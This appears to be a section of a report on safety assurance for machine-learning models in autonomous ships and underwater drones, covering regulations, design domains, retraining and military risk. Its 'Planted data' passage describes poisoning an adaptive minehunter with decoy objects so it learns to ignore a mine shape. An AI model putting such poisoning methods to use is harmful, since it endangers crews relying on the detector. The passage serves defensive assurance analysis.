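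The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, so it applies to an armed USV but not to an unarmed survey boat, even if both use the same detector. It requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a further update as pending.

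JSP 936 allows military projects to depart from requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the added risk. Its cover note describes many requirements as an "aiming point" because the supporting tools are still in development. However, staff must not adopt the AI if the remaining uncertainty is too great.

### Who has to comply, and with what numbers

| Document | Who has to comply | Unfamiliar conditions | Opponents | Maximum error rate |
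|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO code | Nobody, unless a flag state makes it a condition of approval | Defined limits and fallback states | Unauthorised access and cyber interference | None |
| Bureau Veritas guidelines | Owners and developers who agree to an assessment | Tests on out-of-distribution inputs | Tests on adversarial inputs | Examples only |
| JSP 936 | Ministry of Defence staff, and suppliers through contracts | Demonstrated safe behaviour outside the domain | Misleading inputs and tampered data | Set by each project |
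| Directive 3000.09 | US Department of Defense, for weapons | Realistic testing | Adversaries who adapt | None |

AMLAS is a method rather than a rule, and its users set their own error limits. IEC 61508, which the IMO code cites in footnotes, contains general numerical thresholds. For safety functions in continuous use, its least demanding level allows between one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and one per million hours. By the 3/*r* rule, demonstrating even the looser limit would take 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years with one vessel. Assessors therefore also need evidence about how engineers designed and built the system.

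A single threshold for every vessel would be hard to justify. A detector that misses one buoy in 100 might be adequate on a slow survey boat with a reliable radar, but not on a fast ferry. JSP 936 therefore has no common scale and ties the required confidence to how heavily people will rely on the system. But this means outsiders cannot tell how strict an approval was unless the operator or the authority publishes the figure.

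### Can anyone write down a learned model's design domain?

The IMO code, the Bureau Veritas guidelines and JSP 936 all depend on a written description of the design domain. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue that such a description suits ordinary machines much better than learned models.

An engineer can rate a pump for use between −10 and 40°C because physics explains how cold and heat affect its parts, and a thermometer shows whether the pump is within that range. For a camera model, developers usually list conditions that people find difficult, such as fog and rain. But the model processes arrays of numbers, and its accuracy may depend on something nobody thought to list. Ryan and McDermid give the example of a detector that identified street art on a building as a bus, a scene that limits on weather and road type would not have excluded.

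For example, a design domain that specified the location, the pipeline and the sonar would have covered both pipeline surveys near Porto, yet detectors trained on one survey did very badly on the other. An operator could have added the suspected causes, sand and altitude, to the design domain afterwards, but would still not have known which other conditions to include.

Ryan and McDermid conclude that defining the domain more precisely in writing, running more tests and adding training data may close some gaps but can also create false confidence. JSP 936 supports part of their premise, warning in its guidance on artificial training data that AI can rely on different features from those a person would use.

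### Replies to the objection

A written domain is useful even if it does not predict where the model will work. Operators can use it to check where the vessel may go, and developers can use it to decide which data to collect and which tests to run. Ryan and McDermid would keep it for these purposes, but they object to treating it as evidence that the model works everywhere inside the stated limits.

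Testers also don't always need to know which features affect the model's performance. If the USV will stay in one harbour, and its trials cover the same seasons, hours and traffic as its service, unlisted features will appear in the trials about as often as in use. This answers much of the objection for a ferry on a fixed route, but not for a vessel entering new waters, where someone has to judge whether those waters resemble the old ones in the ways that affect the model's performance. Rare features are a problem even on a familiar route. A feature present in 1% of encounters would appear about three times in 300, too few to measure how often the model fails when it is present.

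Ryan and McDermid propose investigating the trained model to find out where it works. Developers would first use the written domain to build the model, then probe it for gaps. For each gap, they would ask whether another part of the system could make it safe, and retrain the model only if the risk were serious and nothing else would reduce it more effectively. It is difficult to translate what happens inside the model into conditions that a safety engineer can recognise, and retraining can also move the gaps. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible the approach would be.

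Simpler versions of the idea already exist. Wille and colleagues report separate scores for each water condition, and Guerneve and colleagues produce sonar detection maps. But these methods only partly solve the problem, because they test only the properties and targets that the researchers chose.

A safety case can also rely less on the model. JSP 936 accepts that some systems can tolerate individual errors if the overall result is acceptable. Under the IMO code, one function can leave its design domain while the ship as a whole stays within its envelope. A radar that stops the boat at a fixed distance has limits that engineers can describe by traditional methods, such as the weakest echo it can detect in a given sea state. If a kayak's echo is too weak to detect, the case for avoiding kayaks still depends on the camera model.

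## How much operational flexibility does assurance cost?

Assurance, the work of justifying confidence that a system is safe enough, can reduce operational flexibility a little or a lot, depending on where the failures occur. In the invented example below, an operator who keeps an AUV ashore on the most turbid fifth of days loses 20% of its missions and cuts its failures per mission by three-quarters. In a muddier estuary, the same turbidity limit would stop most missions. Retraining the model may allow some of them to go ahead, but each new version needs new evidence that it is safe enough. In a simulated sonar study, eight of nine retraining methods improved a detector on missions over changing seabed, and the ninth made it worse.

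### New waters and new models

Let R(θ, P) be the failure rate of a model with parameters θ over a mix of conditions P. Tests before deployment estimate R(θ₀, P₀), where θ₀ is the tested model and P₀ the tested mix. Operators, however, value a vessel that can enter other waters (P₁) and learn from what it meets there, which turns the model into θ₁. The change in its failure rate has two parts:

R(θ₁, P₁) − R(θ₀, P₀) = [R(θ₀, P₁) − R(θ₀, P₀)] + [R(θ₁, P₁) − R(θ₀, P₁)].

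The first bracket is the effect of the new waters on the old model, and the second is the effect of retraining. Operators retrain hoping to offset the damage done by the new waters. Nobody can measure either effect before deployment, because there are no data from the new waters and the retrained model doesn't exist yet. An operator can make both brackets zero by staying in tested conditions and freezing the model, but this gives up the flexibility to work in new waters and update the model.

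### Sailing on fewer days

Suppose an AUV inspects a pipeline once a day, and its failure rate depends on how cloudy the water is.

| Water | Share of days | Failures per 1,000 missions | Failures in 1,000 days if it always sails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Turbid | 20% | 40 | 8 |

If the AUV sails every day, it fails 10 times per 1,000 missions. If it doesn't sail on turbid days, it is available 80% of the time and fails (0.5 + 1.5)/0.8, or 2.5, times per 1,000 missions. If it sails only on clear days, it is available 50% of the time and fails once per 1,000 missions.

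Staying ashore on turbid days prevents far more failures per lost mission than staying ashore on moderate days. Over 1,000 days, excluding turbid days loses 200 missions and prevents eight failures, or 25 missions per failure prevented. Excluding moderate days as well loses another 300 missions and prevents only 1.5 more failures, or 200 missions per failure prevented. An operator willing to give up to 100 missions to prevent one failure should exclude turbid days and keep moderate ones.

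In practice, the operator doesn't know these rates exactly, and the rate for the rarest condition is usually the least certain. In 100 trial missions with this mix, only about 20 would be in turbid water, and there is a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) that none of those 20 would fail. That result would be weak evidence that turbid water is safe, because the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would still be nearly 140 per 1,000. At that rate, sailing every day would lead to about 30 failures per 1,000 missions instead of 10.

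The operator also has to recognise a turbid day. If one in ten turbid missions goes ahead by mistake, the failure rate rises from 2.5 to 3.4 per 1,000. Water can also turn cloudy during a dive, so the AUV needs a fallback for missions already under way.

### Adapting between missions

Operators can try to improve the model's performance in turbid water instead of avoiding those conditions. If retraining cut the failure rate in turbid water from 40 to 10 per 1,000 and changed nothing else, the AUV could sail every day with an overall failure rate of 4 per 1,000.

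The US Navy retrains the models that find mines in sonar images from its underwater drones. Alex Campbell of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit told Bloomberg in 2024 that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii, and that opponents keep changing their tactics. Engineers do the retraining ashore and send the updated models to the drones when the drones surface. An update used to take six months and now takes less than a week.

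*US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Navy awarded the software company Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand this work. Domino's chief operating officer said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year, but this was a supplier's hypothetical example. The figures that Stone and Bloomberg report cover update speed and sailors' workload, and a fast update can still produce a poor detector.

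Retraining ashore at least lets engineers test the new version before anyone relies on it. In a week, they can run it on thousands of recorded images but can't build up much experience at sea. One AUV running continuously for a week accumulates 168 hours, which, if there are no failures, supports a claim of less than one failure in 56 hours by the 3/*r* rule.

### Adapting during a mission

An AUV can also adapt while it works. In *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system*, de Bodinat, Guerneve and colleagues (2020) simulated this for sonar automatic target recognition (ATR). They created 160 artificial environments, or domains, by combining eight noise levels with seabeds of varying difficulty, and generated 500 side-scan images of each. One image in five contained a cone, a cylinder or a wedge.

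They trained a detector on 49 of the easier domains, mostly flat or rippled seabed, and then ran it on simulated missions of 100 images. During each mission, an operator supplied correct labels, and the software retrained the detector after every ten images. The retraining used recent mission images, images that were hard for the detector, or images that resembled the current seabed. The software could also add ten images from the original training data, chosen at random or by similarity. The table shows the change in mean average precision, in points out of 100, from a starting score of about 81.

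| Original images added | One domain per mission | Several domains per mission |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.2 to +5.5 | −4.0 to +1.1 |
| Random | +5.3 to +6.3 | +3.6 to +4.8 |
| Similar to the current seabed | +6.1 to +7.1 | +3.8 to +5.3 |

The loss of 4 points came from retraining on only the ten latest images while the seabed kept changing. This result contradicts the researchers' claim that every method improved performance. The same method gained 3.6 points when ten random original images were added.

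These gains depended on correct labels, which would be hard to get while the AUV was underwater. De Bodinat and colleagues estimate that an expert needs about ten seconds to label an image. But an uncompressed image of 1,000 by 500 pixels, at one byte per pixel, contains four million bits and would take almost seven minutes to send over an acoustic link carrying 10,000 bits per second. The AUV could train on its own detections instead, but if it missed a mine, it would learn to treat that mine as background.

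A vessel can also adapt without changing its controller's parameters. *Make Your AUV Adaptive* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the controller of a simulated AUV estimates of the surrounding flow as extra inputs, so its commands can change with the water. In simulation, it scored better than a controller without these inputs. The adaptive controller that steered two different vessels without retuning worked on a similar principle. Developers can freeze such a network before deployment, which fixes its possible behaviour, and test how it responds to a range of currents, although they cannot test every current.

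### Forgetting

When a network trains only on new examples, nothing in the loss function penalises errors on the old ones. Training can therefore overwrite what the network had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The 4-point loss is consistent with forgetting but does not measure it directly, because the researchers did not retest the detector on its original 49 domains. Adding original images may also have helped simply by providing more data.

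Forgetting can cancel the benefit of an update without anyone noticing. Suppose engineers retrain the pipeline AUV on turbid images alone. Its failure rate in turbid water halves from 40 to 20 per 1,000, but its rate in clear water rises from 1 to 10. Over the year, the overall rate is now

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 10.5 per 1,000,

slightly worse than before. A team that tested the new model only in turbid water would report a great success. Keeping a varied set of old images for training, and another for testing, is a cheap precaution.

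### Planted data

A model that learns in service also learns from whatever an opponent puts in front of it. Planting training data to change a model's behaviour is called poisoning. The backdoor in the Plymouth trials required access to the developers' computers, but an opponent might poison an adaptive minehunter by placing objects on the seabed.

For example, the opponent scatters harmless objects shaped like a new type of mine. Operators inspect them and label them harmless. After a few updates, the detector ignores that shape, and the opponent lays the real mines. Checking the labels would not expose the attack, because every label was correct.

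Some ways of choosing training images would make such an attack easier. One method that de Bodinat and colleagues tested favours images on which the detector makes large errors. If 5 of 100 images contain decoys, and the loss on each is ten times that on an ordinary image, decoys could at first make up about a third of the selected images. The study did not include planted objects, so it is unknown how well the attack would work. Mixing in old images should weaken it if they include real targets of a similar shape. A filter for tampered images, like the one in the Plymouth trials, would probably help less, because a photograph of a decoy has not been altered.

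### What has to be shown again

Some earlier evidence no longer applies after retraining, while other parts survive.

| Evidence from before the update | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in each condition | No. Developers have to retest old conditions as well as new ones. |
| Failure-free hours at sea | Only as prior evidence about a similar model. |
| Proofs about the network | No. A proof applies to one set of parameters. |
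| Alarm threshold of a runtime monitor | Not if the monitor uses the network's own features, which retraining changes. |
| Tests of a separate radar stop | Yes, if the update leaves its software and timing unchanged. |

Developers can repeat some of these tests quickly. They can run a new detector on every recorded image from earlier trials in a few hours. A new controller is harder to test because its commands take the vessel into states that the old recordings don't contain. Recorded tests also become less reliable with reuse. If developers use the same images to choose between dozens of versions, the highest score will partly reflect luck on those images.

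Under its voluntary code for autonomous ships, IMO expects an additional survey after major modifications, which may include updates affecting the "compatibility, security and stability" of software. Retraining a detector could leave all three intact and still cause it to miss more kayaks. The list of examples is open-ended, so one flag state could count retraining as a major modification while another treats it as routine. Operators should also re-evaluate the ship's concept of operations, the document that describes its functions and limits, after any software change. If that document changes, they should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

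In *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026), the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) proposed recording the certified software version in the documents attached to a ship's certificate. The version number would also show when an update needed re-verification or a new survey. The form that IMO adopted two months later has no field for the software version. A surveyor can still find the version elsewhere, but the record attached to the certificate does not identify the model the flag state approved.

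Approving a model by version number would work if engineers updated it every few months. But the simulated sonar detector, retrained every ten images, would go through about ten versions in one short mission, so an authority could realistically approve only the updating procedure: which data it may use, what tests each version must pass on board, and when the AUV must return to the previous version.

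### Narrow limits and frozen models

The most cautious policy is to approve one version of a model for stated conditions and allow no learning in service. Aviation regulators come closest to this policy. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain", with control over which configuration is in use. Slides from NASA show that early guidance covered models that finish learning before use. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's first proposal left reinforcement learning for later. This approach does not prohibit updates, but it makes each one a deliberate engineering change.

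A frozen model's main advantage is that evidence about it accumulates. If 31 survey vessels ran continuously for a year on one version without a failure, they would support a claim of less than one failure in about 90,000 hours. With monthly updates, the figure would fall to about 7,500 hours, because each version would run for only a month. Investigators can also rerun the same model on recorded data after an accident.

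Operating limits can rule out many more missions in a new sea area. Suppose the pipeline AUV moves to an estuary where 60% of days are turbid. If it still stays ashore on those days, its availability falls from 80% to 40%. The old failure rates may not apply even on the remaining days, since unlisted differences can matter as much as they did between the two pipeline surveys near Porto.

Freezing the model prevents an adaptive opponent from poisoning it in service, but gives that opponent a fixed target to practise against, as the Go program KataGo was. An opponent who finds a weakness in a frozen detector can exploit it on every vessel in the fleet until the next version is approved, which could take months.

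### Flexible models inside verified limits

The best-developed case for letting the model change is Lui Sha's Simplex arrangement, in which a simple verified controller can take over from a complex one. Engineers verify the limits once, and the learned part can then adapt freely inside them. The robotic fish that could adjust a tail movement only within a measured range used a milder version of the same idea.

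This policy transfers well to new waters when the limits depend on a few measurable quantities. An operator can measure the current, the depth and the strength of the thrusters much more easily than they can check whether a million-pixel image resembles the training data. If the current is stronger than the engineers assumed, they can recalculate the stopping distance without retraining anything.

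Switching to a simple, verified backup works much less well for recognition, because nobody has a mine detector of that kind that could take over from a learned one. The closest equivalent is a rule limiting how people use the detector's output. For example, operators could treat an area as uncleared if the detector found too few simulated targets there during the mission. That rule limits the harm from missed mines only if the simulated targets resemble the real ones.

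An opponent who fools the learned model can't push the vessel past its limits without also fooling the sensors used to enforce them. But the opponent can exploit the limits. If a floating decoy makes a USV stop for ten minutes, 30 decoys a day would stop it for five hours. Safety engineers might accept this delay, while a naval commander might consider the mission lost.

### Wider limits as experience accumulates

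Under a gradual approach, a vessel starts with narrow limits and later qualifies for wider ones. At the level of the rules, IACS's *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)* backs the IMO code's planned experience-building phase and offers to contribute lessons to the mandatory version. For individual ships, provisional certificates allow a similar start with limited trials. During the trials, operators should add further protection, such as a mode of operation different from that of the final design.

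Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, propose a similar scheme for the Royal Navy. An autonomous system would first receive interim accreditation for a specific environment, then full accreditation after extensive use with consistently safe results. The authorities could withdraw full accreditation at any time. The researchers argue that nobody can fully assure a system's response to novel situations, but that repeated good performance can justify some trust, as it does with people.

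The main difficulty is time. To show that a retrained model fails on fewer than 10 in 1,000 turbid missions, the pipeline AUV's operator would need about 300 such missions without a failure. With 73 turbid days a year, one AUV would need just over four years. Ten AUVs could finish in five months, but their missions would cover the same few storms. The model would also have to stay unchanged throughout, so it could not learn from those missions.

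When a system moves to a new sea area, someone has to decide how much its record from earlier areas should count. No single discount would suit every site, since the salmon-counting models needed local data on some rivers but not on others. A short supervised trial at each new site, with the old limits in force until it ends, would at least show whether the model needs local data there.

Experience is weakest as evidence about an opponent, because an opponent may do nothing until the authorities have widened the limits. Exercises in which a skilled team tries to deceive the vessel would be more informative than the same number of uneventful patrols.

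### Greater uncertainty without a crew, or in war

The case for accepting more risk is strongest when the alternative is to send people. Sending an AUV into a minefield instead of a crewed ship risks money rather than lives. Spayne and colleagues describe how the Royal Navy already handles such choices. Senior people called duty holders can authorise departures from normal rules for military gain, and a greater risk to life requires a more senior duty holder. The researchers also imagine a crew leaving its warship before an extremely dangerous operation and letting the ship fight under its own control.

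American policy favours speed more strongly. The US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, issued its AI strategy on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the strategy's central claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Pete Hegseth describes barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this approach measures success by how quickly the department adopts technology, not by how reliable the technology is.

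There is a serious argument for the American position. If mines have closed a strait, waiting four years for evidence is also dangerous. Opponents change their mines and tactics, so a model's long record may reflect its performance against threats that no longer exist. Frequent updates also give an opponent less time to practise against any one version, although in the Go experiments retrained attackers could still beat retrained defenders.

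But an empty vessel can still put other people at risk, as in the Lake Erie collision. In minehunting, a missed mine most endangers the crews who later use the channel. If a channel contains ten mines and a detector has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, it has only a 60% chance of finding them all. In unfamiliar waters, the detection rate could be much lower, and an opponent would try to lower it.

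Military need can justify accepting a risk, but commanders still have to know how large the risk is. A commander who knows that a detector misses 5% of mines can send a second vehicle or keep tankers out for another day. If the miss rate hasn't been measured on a new seabed, the commander can't tell whether either precaution is enough. So even in an emergency, it would be worth taking a few hours to lay dummy mines in the new area and count how many the detector finds.
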